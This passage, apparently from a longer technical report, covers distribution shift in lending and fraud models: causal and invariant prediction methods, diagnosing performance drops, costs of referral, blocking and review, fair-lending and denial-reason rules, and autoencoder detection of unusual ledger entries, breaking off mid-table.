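Finally, the causes must take values that the training records cover. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes this among its requirements for a causal predictor to carry over to new conditions. One method, *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024), estimates how common each combination of stable features was in training, so its users can tell when the records don't cover a case.

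### Learning which relations are stable

A lender that doesn't know the causal graph can look for stable relations in its own past data. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) compares data from several environments, such as regions or years, and assumes that the mechanism producing the outcome is the same in all of them.

1. For every subset of the recorded fields, test whether the outcome has the same relation to that subset in every environment.
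2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report the fields that appear in all of the subsets kept.

With records from before and during the holiday, any subset that includes the mark fails. Debt burden alone passes. The empty subset also passes, because 10% of borrowers default in both periods. These two subsets have no field in common, so ICP returns nothing. If the lender adds a region where 80% of borrowers have heavy debts, the overall default rate there is 13.6%, so the empty subset fails and ICP correctly returns debt burden.

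In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note that invariant causal prediction (ICP) often returns nothing, for example because the environments are too alike or a hidden variable confounds the outcome. Testing every subset of fields also takes a lot of computation as the number of fields grows, since 20 fields have more than a million subsets.

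Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) avoids the search by training one model with a constraint. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the objective, which in slightly simpler notation is

minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w, where w must also minimise Rₑ(w∘φ) in each environment e

Here φ turns the recorded fields into a set of signals, w turns the signals into a prediction, and Rₑ is the average error in environment e. The same w must minimize Rₑ in every environment. If φ keeps only the mark, no w can do this, because the best prediction for an unmarked borrower is 2.4% before the holiday and 8.4% during it.

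Both methods can miss an instability that did not appear in the training environments. Kostin and colleagues give an example in which an outcome has two causes and two symptoms, and the training environments differ only in the first cause. In the new conditions, both causes and one of the symptoms shift by an amount t, measured in standard deviations of the random noise in each variable. IRM produces the ordinary model on all four fields because there is no evidence in the training data that the shifted symptom is unreliable. ICP selects only the first cause. Both models' errors grow without limit as t increases.

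The same example shows what caution costs. In the new conditions, the average squared errors are:

| Fields used | Error |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The model with all four fields is the best of the three until t reaches about 1.2. Dropping the stable symptom as well, just because it isn't a cause, raises the error from 1/2 to 1.

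A lender's records from years without a payment holiday contain no evidence that ICP or IRM could use to reject the marks. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, which deals mostly with images, that the theory behind such methods tends to assume more training environments, and more varied ones, than people actually have.

### Tests on real tables

Causal predictors did not generalize better in the largest test on tabular data. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came divided into groups, such as people of different races, so they could train models on some groups and test them on others.

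They used published research to sort the fields by causal role. When predicting diabetes, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure as an effect. A wider "arguably causal" set added fields such as obesity, which could both influence diabetes and be influenced by it. They then trained ordinary and causal models, about 42,000 in all for the main results.

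Models that used all the fields were the most accurate on all 16 tasks, within statistical error, for both familiar and new groups. Models that used the wider set of causal fields were more accurate than those that used the narrow set on every task. On seven tasks, models restricted to clear causes often did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. Five tasks had fields known to be effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal fields improved accuracy on new groups.

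Nastl and Hardt could run invariant risk minimization (IRM) and related specialized methods on eight tasks, and these methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the wider causal set. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) found causes in only one of six tasks.

Some of this gap probably comes from discarding information. The income task had 23 fields, and only four counted as clear causes. But Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of fields for each task, and none did significantly better than the full set, except a few in a task about pupils' answers to exercises.

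*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps and found that many of the supposed causes had the least stable relations to the outcome, while many of the other fields were stable. This suggests either that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some fields or that there were hidden confounders. When Machlanski and colleagues ran a simulation that reversed the effect of the non-causal fields between training and testing, the causal predictor predicted better.

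The reply explains the result but doesn't make causal selection easier to use. A lender would have to classify its fields with the same kind of incomplete knowledge, and its files also omit causes. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, but they doubt that its assumptions hold in typical tabular data.

None of the 16 tasks is about loan default or fraud; the nearest ones predict income, poverty and unemployment. There appear to be very few published tests of causal predictors on real credit or fraud data. Differences between groups of people also may not resemble a policy that changes what a field means overnight. The evidence supports using all the fields by default, and correcting or removing one when the lender knows that something has changed how its values arise.

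### Choosing between models with a few new outcomes

If the lender has a small sample of outcomes from the new conditions, it could train several candidate models on its large old dataset, each with a different set of fields, and use the new sample to choose between them. Kostin and colleagues worked out when this is possible for linear regression.

The procedure first discards candidates whose predictions differ too much from those of a model trained on the new sample alone. It then combines the remaining candidates, drops those too far from the combination, and repeats. The result is never much worse than the model trained on the new sample alone, and it can be far better if one of the candidates is good.

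Whether the procedure finds the good candidate depends on the margin Δ, the difference between the candidates' average squared errors under the new conditions. With plenty of old data, the number of new outcomes needed is roughly proportional to

log(number of remaining candidates) / Δ

plus a minimum that depends on the number of fields. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new sample can require a number proportional to 1/Δ² instead. For a margin of 0.01, that is the difference between something like 100 outcomes and 10,000, ignoring constants that the theory doesn't pin down.

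Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this limitation. With two candidates and far fewer than 1/Δ new outcomes, every method will in some situations have a good chance of falling short of the better candidate's accuracy by an amount comparable to Δ. But choosing the worse of the two candidates lowers accuracy by only Δ.

Causal knowledge is most useful after a large shift. In the paper's linear models, the error of an unstable candidate grows with the square of the shift, so a few outcomes can be enough to identify it. After a small shift, the candidates perform similarly, and a few outcomes aren't enough to tell them apart. The numerical results don't transfer directly to lending, because the experiments used a laboratory light tunnel and gene activity, and default is a yes-or-no outcome. Lenders also have to wait for outcomes, and a payment holiday removes even the early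 ones.

### Explaining a fall in performance

Once outcomes do arrive, the lender can ask why its model got worse. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the increase in error into three parts. Suppose a lender has these applicants and error rates:

| Applicants | Old share | New share | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
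| Salaried | 60% | 30% | 4% | 6% |
| Self-employed | 40% | 40% | 10% | 12% |
| Platform workers | 0% | 30% | unknown | 25% |

The overall error rate has risen from 6.4% to 14.1%. To compare similar applicants across the two periods, the method builds a shared population weighted toward groups that are common in both. Each group's weight is proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its old and new shares. Here, this makes the shared population half salaried and half self-employed. With real files, the weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish old cases from new ones.

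- Moving from the old population to the shared one, at the old error rates, raises the error from 6.4% to 7%. This 0.6 points comes from having more of the familiar applicants whom the model finds hard.
- Switching to the new error rates raises it from 7% to 9%. These 2 points come from a changed relation between inputs and outcome.
- Moving to the new population raises it from 9% to 14.1%. These 5.1 points come from applicants who were rare or absent in training, here mostly the platform workers.

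The split is partly a convention. A different shared population would give somewhat different figures, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) shows that a change in inputs and a change in how inputs relate to the outcome can compound each other. But if one part is much larger than the others, as here, that part is a reasonable place to start.

An analyst can also look for the input fields responsible for a drop in accuracy. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) examines a model predicting who has health insurance, which was 84% accurate in Nebraska but 66% accurate in Louisiana. Most of the drop came from a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs, and annual income contributed most, perhaps because the cost of living differs. An average can also hide a group that has fared much worse, and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025)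 tries to detect such groups.

Wang proposes a fixed order of checks for when a credit scorecard's performance falls. The validator first confirms that the fall is larger than chance would explain, then accounts for changes in the lender's products and sales channels, and then for changes in applicants' characteristics within each product and channel. Only the remaining fall counts as a sign that the model itself has deteriorated. This order could stop a lender from rebuilding a sound model when the fall came from selling a new product, but Wang tested it only on simulated data.

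A fault in the data can look like a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with real datasets and simulated faults, in which separating the two generally improved estimates of current performance. If incomes seem to have halved, the lender should check whether a supplier has switched from gross to net pay before retraining any model.

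Each diagnosis supports a different response:

| Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|
| A field is faulty or now means something else | Repair it or correct for the change |
| More familiar but difficult cases | Reweight the old records to match the new mix and refit |
| Same inputs, different outcomes | Label new cases and retrain, or add a field that explains the difference |
| Cases rare or absent in training | Collect outcomes for such cases, then retrain |
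| A serious change, with no outcomes yet to learn from | Withdraw the model from the affected cases |

The three middle responses follow Cai and colleagues. Reweighting can't help with the platform workers, because there are no old records of them to weight. Retraining has to wait for their loans to mature, which may take 18 months. But the lender can recognise platform workers from the application form, so it can stop using the model for their applications today and keep using it for the rest.

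## Deciding what to do with a flagged case

A lender that stops using its model for platform workers still has to answer their applications. It has five main options for these and other flagged cases:

| Action | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | Ask the video maker for two years of bank statements | The lender still doesn't know how people with such income repay |
| Defer to a person | Send the file to a loan officer who knows her trade | It takes time, and the officer may know no more than the model |
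| Use a simpler rule | Lend only if repayments stay below 15% of her lowest monthly income | The rule ignores most of the file and may rely on a faulty field |
| Take a limited or reversible action | Lend 500 instead of 5,000, or hold a payment for 30 minutes | A small loan says little about how she would repay a large one |
| Stop the service | Take no applications from platform workers for now | The lender turns away good customers and learns nothing about them |

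The right choice depends on what is missing. *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models* (Zhao, Sun and Xu, 2026) argues that a single confidence score can't show whether a financial AI system should look for more evidence, check its reasoning or change its action. A detector should therefore report which fields caused it to flag the case. If the cause is a monthly income of 300,000, a phone call may be enough. For the roof contract, an accounting policy is missing.

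### Why refusing is not automatically safe

Declining or blocking every unfamiliar case can mean losing profit. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 300 and a default loses 3,000. If the video maker's true default risk is 2%, declining her gives up 0.98 × 300 − 0.02 × 3,000 = 234 on average. Declining her also leaves the lender with no repayment record, so the next video maker will be just as unfamiliar.

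Suppose a bank flags a transfer of 2,000 to a new account. If the transfer is fraudulent and the money would be unrecoverable, blocking it saves 2,000. If it is honest and the block causes harm worth 90, blocking is worthwhile only when the chance of fraud is above 90/2,090, or 4.3%. But the transfer might be the deposit on a flat that the customer will lose if the payment is blocked. If that harm is worth 2,000, the break-even chance of fraud rises to 50%. A short hold while the bank phones the customer could avoid most of either loss.

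Blocking a market order, an instruction to buy or sell immediately at the best available price, can be riskier still. Suppose a firm has borrowed 10,000 shares and sold them at 50, so it loses money if the price rises. The price jumps to 53, the firm's program places a market order to buy the shares back, and a detector flags the jump. If the system blocks the order and the price rises to 58, the firm loses another 50,000. If the order goes through when few people are selling, the firm may pay far more than 53. A more limited action is to buy 1,000 shares at no more than 54 while checking the price against a second source.

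### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be an applicant's default risk. Declining earns nothing, and approving earns on average

300(1 − p) − 3,000p = 300 − 3,300p

so approval breaks even at a risk of 9.1%. A perfect reviewer who costs 40 would approve only the applicants who will repay, which earns 260 − 300p. That is better than approving everyone if the risk is above 1.3%, and better than declining everyone if it is below 86.7%.

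Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose one catches 70% of future defaulters and wrongly declines 10% of good applicants. A review then earns

0.9 × 300(1 − p) − 0.3 × 3,000p − 40 = 230 − 1,170p

and is worth using only between 3.3% and 19.7%.

| Default risk | Approve | Decline | Perfect reviewer | Imperfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 234 | 0 | 254 | 207 |
| 9% | 3 | 0 | 233 | 125 |
| 15% | −195 | 0 | 215 | 55 |
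| 30% | −690 | 0 | 170 | −121 |

At a default risk of 30%, the imperfect reviewer approves 63 good applicants and 9 future defaulters out of every 100. The good loans earn 18,900, but the defaults lose 27,000 and the reviews cost 4,000.

### Chow's rule

The calculation for the perfect reviewer is a version of a rule that Chow published in 1970. In its simplest form, any wrong decision costs 1 and a referral costs c. The expected cost of deciding automatically is the probability of being wrong, so the system should refer the case when that probability is higher than c. For two outcomes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule in a form that, for a loan, means

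approve if p < c; refer if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c; decline if p > 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the system refers applicants whose risk is between 20% and 80%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c vary from case to case, which would suit a lender whose more complicated files take longer to read.

In lending, approving an applicant who defaults loses 3,000, and declining a good applicant gives up 300. A perfect review that costs 40 is therefore better than approving outright if the probability of default, p, is above 40/3,000, or 1.3%, and better than declining outright if p is below 1 − 40/300, or 86.7%.

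Chow's rule is vulnerable to errors in p. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. A good model's estimates may be close enough for familiar cases. But the 98.9% default risk for the borrower with fifteen late payments is unsupported, and Chow's rule would still decline him without a review.

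### When the risk is a range

For the video maker, the lender may have only a range of possible risks, such as 2% to 60%. It could use the midpoint, but nothing in its files supports that choice. Zhao and colleagues point out that an uncertainty estimate calibrated under one set of conditions may fail after a shift, so the width of the range is uncertain too.

The lender doesn't always need a precise estimate of risk. With the imperfect reviewer, it can approve an applicant whose risk is somewhere between 0.5% and 3%, and decline one whose risk is somewhere between 25% and 60%. The decision is difficult when different parts of the range call for different actions.

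One approach is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between what an action earns and what the best action would have earned. For a risk between 2% and 20%:

| Action | Regret if the risk is 2% | Regret if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 360 |
| Decline | 234 | 0 |
| Imperfect review | 27 | 4 |

Here the lender should pay for the review. If the range extends to 60%, the review's maximum regret rises to 472 and declining becomes the better choice by this standard. The standard is cautious because it gives the worst case full weight, however unlikely.

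It also leaves out what the lender could learn. Suppose 1,000 platform workers apply, and all have the same default risk, which is equally likely to be 2% or 14%. Approving everyone earns 36,000 on average but loses 162,000 if the risk is 14%. If the lender first approves 100 at random, it can expect about 2 defaults or about 14, which is usually enough to show which risk is correct. It then lends to the other 900 only if the risk is 2%. This earns about 109,000 on average, provided they still want loans when the outcomes arrive, perhaps 18 months later.

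### Learning to defer

Chow's rule doesn't distinguish between reviewers. Learning to defer uses records of people's past decisions to estimate which cases a person is more likely than the model to get right, and passes those cases to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for fraud detection, where a missed fraud and a false alarm have different costs. It needs a decision from only one reviewer per past case. It uses these decisions to estimate each reviewer's chance of error on each new case, then assigns the cases to minimise the total cost without exceeding anyone's workload limit.

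The workload limit changes who should get which case. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one file. On an easy file, Ana has a 5% chance of error and Ben has 6%. On a hard file, she has a 10% chance and he has 40%. Ana is better at both, but she should take the hard file and Ben the easy one, because that gives 0.16 expected errors instead of 0.45. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that methods without workload limits would give her both. It adds that, because of selective labels, the records can't show whether a reviewer was right to decline a purchase.

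Alves and colleagues tested their method with teams of nine synthetic analysts. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) describes a related dataset with 50 synthetic analysts and 300 test scenarios. Tests like these are useful for comparing ways of assigning work, but they provide little evidence about the accuracy of real staff.

Estimates of reviewers' accuracy also come from past cases, which is a further problem when a case is unfamiliar. If nobody at the lender has reviewed a video maker's application, the lender can't tell from its records who would do it well.

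### A simulated payment system with too few reviewers

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Pix payments settle in seconds, and the paying bank can't reverse them. In 2025, the official recovery process returned 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes during the day and 60 minutes at night. In the simulation, the payment goes through if nobody reviews it before the hold ends.

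The simulation had 1.08 million accounts and about 36 million payments a month. The researchers trained a model on ten days of data to score payments, then tested several rules on the next 20 days. The fixed rule sends payments above a certain score to reviewers and blocks those above a higher score. The queue-aware rule leaves all blocking to the reviewers and raises the score needed for a review as the queue grows. The main comparison used 20 simulated populations.

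| Rule | Reviewers | Stolen money caught before payment | Stolen money lost | Alerts that expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything pass | none | 0% | 78.5% | none issued |
| Fixed | 6 | 56.5% | 12.1% | 2% |
| Fixed | 3 | 24.4% | 32.0% | 77% |
| Queue-aware | 6 | 51.6% | 22.1% | 1% |
| Queue-aware | 3 | 40.2% | 31.4% | 12% |

With six reviewers, the fixed rule does better than the queue-aware rule because it blocks the most suspicious payments without using the reviewers' time. With three, most of the fixed rule's alerts expire, and the difference in losses between the two rules could be due to chance. An exploratory run with four reviewers suggested that the queue-aware rule did better, but ten further simulations did not confirm this.

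The losses are similar with three reviewers partly because the simulation applies the same rule at every bank, so another bank can stop stolen money when the fraudsters try to move it on. A bank acting alone can't count on this, so the share of fraud caught before payment is more relevant to it, and the queue-aware rule is clearly better on that measure.

Shift timing mattered as much as team size. When the six reviewers' hours were spread evenly over the day instead of following the volume of payments, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired.

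The simulation also shows how harmful blocking can be. When the researchers added noise to the scores until their AUROC fell to 70%, the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 honest payments because so many payments had the maximum score. If each wrongful block does harm worth 50 reais plus 2% of the payment, as the researchers assumed, the rule cost about ten times as much as letting every payment through.

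These results depend on assumptions about the reviewers. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that a typical review takes six minutes, and that reviewers stop 85% of the account takeovers they see but only 55% of scams in which the victim authorises the payment. They also warn that the loss figures are optimistic, since there are no public data on how well real banks' scores work.

### Reviewers who trust the model too much

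Reviewers may accept a model's output without checking it properly, a tendency known as automation bias. Suppose the imperfect reviewer accepts the model's "approve" on half of the files without checking them. He then catches 35% of future defaulters instead of 70%, and wrongly declines 5% of good applicants instead of 10%. The range in which he is worth using narrows from 3.3–19.7% to 5.2–11.0%.

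A review is most valuable at the break-even risk of 9.1%, where it adds about

273 × (share of defaulters caught − share of good applicants declined) − 40

If the two shares are less than about 15 percentage points apart, the review isn't worth 40 at any level of risk.

Lack of experience can have the same effect. The reviewer's 70% and 10% describe his work on familiar files, and he may do much worse with advertising income. The fraud studies above can't show how common either problem is, because they use synthetic analysts or assume the analysts' accuracy.

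A lender can test its staff by hiding the model's output until they have recorded a decision, and by mixing in old files with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong. No such files exist for a new kind of applicant, but the lender can still have two people review the same applications separately. If they often disagree, at least one is unreliable, though they may also agree and both be wrong.

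### When flags arrive together

Suppose a team can review 200 files a day and normally receives 160. A large payroll company then changes the format of its payslips, and for five days the detector flags 1,000 files a day. By the end of the week, 4,000 files are waiting. Even if the detector then goes back to flagging 160 files a day, the team can clear only 40 of the waiting files a day, so the backlog will last 100 working days.

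Adjusting to the queue has limits. When Zeimarani and colleagues raised the fraud rate to five times its normal level and kept the team at six, every rule caught only 9% to 16% of the stolen money before payment. Under the queue-aware rule, 56% of alerts expired because the threshold had already reached its maximum.

The lender should first group the flags by cause. If most of the 4,000 files have the new payslip format, someone can read 50 of them, fix how the software reads the payslips, and run the rest through the model again.

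It can then rank the remaining files by how much a review adds to the best automatic decision. With the imperfect reviewer, a review adds 15 at a default risk of 4%, 122 at 9% and 55 at 15%. At 30% it adds nothing, so a queue sorted from highest to lowest risk would put the least useful reviews first. Larger loans should move up the list, and files that take longer to read should move down. Since risk estimates for unfamiliar applicants are unreliable, the lender should also reserve some of its reviews for a random sample of flagged files.

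A fallback is easier to choose before the queue overflows. For example, a lender could decide to limit applicants of one type to small loans once 400 of their files are waiting, and to stop accepting them at 1,000. A payment system might let small payments through and refuse large ones. The plan should also cover who can lift the restriction and what happens to a case that reaches its deadline. Raising the detector's threshold also shortens the queue, but it sends more unfamiliar cases to the model just when there are more of them.

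### Unequal flagging

Detectors are likely to flag people with short or unusual financial histories more often than others. The World Bank explains that past discrimination left women with less of a formal financial history, and that models trained on such records reproduce unequal access to credit.

A detector can have an acceptable overall false-alarm rate and still wrongly flag one group far more often than others. Suppose recent immigrants make up 5% of familiar applicants, and the detector wrongly flags 10.5% of them and 0.5% of everyone else. Its overall false-alarm rate is 1%, as the lender intended, but a recent immigrant is 21 times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

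The effect on applicants depends on what the lender does after flagging them. If the lender declines everyone it flags, these applicants never build a repayment record with it and remain unfamiliar. If it sends them to a reviewer, they wait longer, but some will get loans that the model would have refused. The lender should compare groups by how often it flags them, how long they wait, how many it approves and how many of those default. Separate thresholds for short and long histories could equalise the false alarms, but would leave more people with short histories to a model that has little basis for judging them.

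In 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the regulation no longer treats a neutral practice as discrimination just because it affects one group more. It still forbids using a neutral criterion as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage people with a protected characteristic. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and notes that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and state laws are unchanged. In August, Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reported that a lawsuit against the rule was continuing and that Illinois had adopted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions.

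### Giving reasons for a denial

American lenders must also explain denials. Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed consumer application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it declines, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* that the lender can't just cite internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

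The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. If one factor leads to automatic denial, the lender must name it. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two guidance circulars about these notices, including one on complex algorithms (Federal Register, 2025). The withdrawal did not change the regulation.

The commentary doesn't mention detectors for unfamiliar cases, but "your application was unusual" would probably not meet its requirements as a reason for denial, because it doesn't identify any factor in the application. If a flag leads directly to a denial, the lender has to work out what caused the flag. That can be hard when the cause is a combination of factors, such as a high income with a low existing credit limit. In that case, it would be false to give "insufficient income" as the reason just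 because it appears on a standard list.

ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a similar case. A bank declined a mortgage applicant with a strong credit score and sufficient income because it couldn't tell whether the income would continue. The journal advises against "insufficient income" and suggests "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". That wording could suit the video maker too, if the lender's real doubt is whether her advertising income will last.

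"Incomplete application" is a valid reason only if the lender lacks enough data to decide and the applicant could supply what is missing. Missing bank statements could qualify, but a lack of similar past borrowers would not, since the applicant can't supply those.

If the model neither approves nor declines an applicant and a reviewer then declines her, the commentary requires reasons for the denial from both stages. Reviewers therefore need to record the specific facts behind each denial when they make it.

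## Finding unusual journal entries in a ledger

A company's ledger for one year can hold hundreds of thousands of entries, but its auditor has time to examine only a small number in detail. That number is the review budget. The auditor has to choose which entries to examine without any outcomes to learn from.

### What journal entry testing is for

Suppose a finance director's bonus depends on sales. On 31 December she debits Receivables 500,000 and credits Sales 500,000 for sales that never happened. The entry balances, and the controls that would stop a clerk may not stop her because she has the authority to override them. To find such entries, auditors use journal entry testing, in which they select postings from the general ledger and compare them with invoices, contracts and the explanations of whoever made them.

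International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 240, the fraud standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), requires auditors to test journal entries. The IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that management has the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud. The auditor must obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements as a whole contain no material misstatement due to fraud. According to Ciferi, an audit-guidance website, the auditor must always treat management override of controls as a risk and respond by testing journal entries, checking accounting estimates for bias, and asking whether significant unusual transactions have a business reason.

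IAASB (2025) announced a revised version of the standard, which applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For companies that report by calendar year, the earlier version still governs the audit of 2026, and the revised one applies from 2027. Both versions require journal entry testing.

Auditors need to understand a company to choose which of its journal entries to examine. AUASB's *Additional Considerations that May Inform the Auditor When Selecting Journal Entries*, an appendix to the Australian auditing standard, starts with how the company initiates, records and corrects transactions, and which types of entry are standard. For example, a monthly salary entry is standard, but a one-off adjustment to Sales after year-end is not.

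### Four kinds of unusual entry

| Kind | Example | What an auditor has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme value | An invoice for 900,000 at a company whose invoices rarely exceed 20,000 | The amount |
| Unseen account | A posting to an account that appears nowhere else in the ledger | The list of accounts in use |
| Unusual combination | A debit to Equipment and a credit to Sales | Both accounts together, since each is in daily use |
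| Anomaly across several entries | A payment of 4,000 recorded as settling an invoice for 1,500 | The payment and the invoice |

An entry for a transaction without a settled accounting rule, such as the roof contract, may belong to none of these kinds.

In *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (2017), Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues call rare individual values "global" anomalies and rare combinations of common values "local" anomalies. They report that auditors tend to associate global anomalies with error. Local anomalies usually carry a higher risk of fraud, because fraudsters try to imitate regular activity.

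### How an autoencoder scores an entry

Schreyer and colleagues describe their study as the first to use deep learning to find anomalies in real, large-scale accounting data. Their autoencoder works as follows:

1. Give every possible value of each field its own column of zeros and ones (one-hot encoding). In a ledger with four accounts, an entry to the third account becomes (0, 0, 1, 0).
2. Train the network to rebuild every row from just three numbers.
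3. Compute each entry's reconstruction error as the average squared difference between the row and its copy.

If the third account has many postings, the copy might be (0.1, 0, 0.9, 0), with an error of (0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.005. An account with a single posting has little influence on training. Its row is (0, 0, 0, 1), but the copy might be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), with an error of 0.365.

The network also learns which values usually appear together. If Rent nearly always appears with the company's bank account, the network will tend to rebuild a Rent entry with that account even if the entry used a different one, and the mismatch raises the error.

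The researchers' final score is a weighted average of the reconstruction error and a measure of how common each of the entry's values is. As the formula is printed, this measure is highest for the most common values, so ordinary entries would get high scores. Anyone reusing the formula should check it against the researchers' published code.

The test used one year of entries from each of two SAP accounting systems, with 95 artificial anomalies planted in one ledger and 100 in the other. The deepest of nine networks flagged 482 of 307,457 lines in the first ledger and 1,080 of 172,990 in the second, including every planted anomaly. The shallowest network flagged 19,233 lines in the first ledger to find the same 95. The other flagged lines included real oddities, such as postings to the wrong account, entries with no currency, and rent payments that differed slightly from the usual ones.

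These figures are optimistic because the researchers considered only models that found every planted anomaly. An auditor doesn't know where the anomalies are, so can't choose a model that way.

### Nine detectors on real ledgers

In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) asked what an auditor would find by reading only the top of a detector's list. They used four one-year ledgers from clients of DATEV, a German accounting-software provider. Each posting is one row with an account, a contra account (the account on the other side of the entry) and eight other fields.

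In each ledger, they altered 1.5% of the postings, giving each one an extreme amount, an extreme payment period, an unseen account, an unseen contra account, or a pair of accounts that never occur together. They also used a public synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries from a fictional seller of garden tools. The ledger's generator had marked 850 of these entries as one of eight kinds of anomaly.

None of the nine detectors uses labels. Four of them are nearest neighbours, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the main ways in which fields vary together), an autoencoder, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses each row into a range of codes instead of a single one. A fifth is an autoencoder that learns its own numerical code for each account. The other four are an isolation forest, LOF, and two detectors called HBOS and ECOD that score how rare each field's value is by itself.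 The table gives the average number of anomalies in the first 100 items:

| Ledger | Nearest neighbours | PCA | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Learned-code autoencoder | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (3,461 postings) | 40 | 32 | 38 | 39 | 12 | 8 |
| A (5,080) | 29 | 15 | 22 | 16 | 19 | 3 |
| B (17,505) | 42 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 8 |
| D (279,975) | 34 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 27 | 11 |
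| Public (102,429 entries) | 17 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 11 |

The three scores of 98 on ledger D came almost entirely from unseen accounts, which made up at least 95.8 of the 98 anomalies. An auditor who read a list of those anomalies would find almost none of the ledger's 1,680 extreme amounts. The unseen accounts were also easy to find without a detector, because ledger D had only 24 accounts before the researchers added 336 new ones. A glance at the list of accounts would have shown them all.

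On the public ledger, PCA, the two standard autoencoders, HBOS and ECOD mostly found rare but legitimate entries. In one run, 96 to 99 of each method's first 100 entries were normal entries on seldom-used accounts, such as wages, rent and utilities.

### What the encoding hides

Eight of the nine detectors received the account field in one-hot form, so an unseen account had its own column, with a single 1 in the whole ledger. PCA and the two standard autoencoders found every unseen account in the three smaller ledgers within the first 100 postings.

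Contra accounts were encoded differently. Ledger D has 12,359 of them, and only the 20 most common in each ledger got their own columns. For the rest, the detectors received only the logarithm of how often the account occurs (frequency encoding). A contra account with one posting gets ln 1 = 0 and one with two gets ln 2 ≈ 0.7, so an unseen contra account looks much like any other that the company seldom uses. None of the nine detectors found more than 15% of the unseen contra accounts in ledger C, or more than 5% in the other ledgers.

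The encoding is a plausible explanation, but the researchers report no run in which every contra account had its own column. The detector also matters. Nearest neighbours used the same one-hot columns as PCA but found at most 13% of the unseen accounts, probably because a new account changes only two columns by 1 each, which adds little distance compared with an extreme amount.

A category check is more reliable for finding unseen accounts and contra accounts. It would list every one that was not in use last year, including those of genuine new customers and suppliers.

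### Fair-share type recall

To measure how well a list covers different kinds of anomaly, Gronewald and colleagues propose fair-share type recall (FSR). It divides the review budget equally among the types. If a type has fewer anomalies than its share, the other types split what is left over. If f is the number of anomalies of a type in the list, c its share and w its weight, then

FSR = Σ w × min(f, c)/c

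where the sum runs over the types and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose an auditor can read ten entries, and there are five equally weighted types of anomaly, with at least ten anomalies of each type. Each type's share is two entries. A list with ten anomalies of one type has a precision of 100%, but its FSR is 0.2 × 2/2 = 0.2. A list with one anomaly of each type and five normal entries has a precision of 50% and an FSR of 5 × 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.5. A list with two anomalies of each type has the maximum FSR of 1. If one type had only a single anomaly, its share would be one entry and each of the other four types would have a share of 2.25.

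The second list contains half as many anomalies as the first but reveals five problems instead of one. That matters because ISA 330, another auditing standard, requires auditors to respond to each risk they have assessed.

On three of the four client ledgers, the detector with the most anomalies did not have the highest FSR:

| Ledger | Most anomalies in first 100 | Its FSR | Highest FSR |
|---|---|---|---|
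| C | Nearest neighbours | 0.57 | Variational autoencoder, 0.65 |
| A | Nearest neighbours | 0.29 | Autoencoder, 0.38 |
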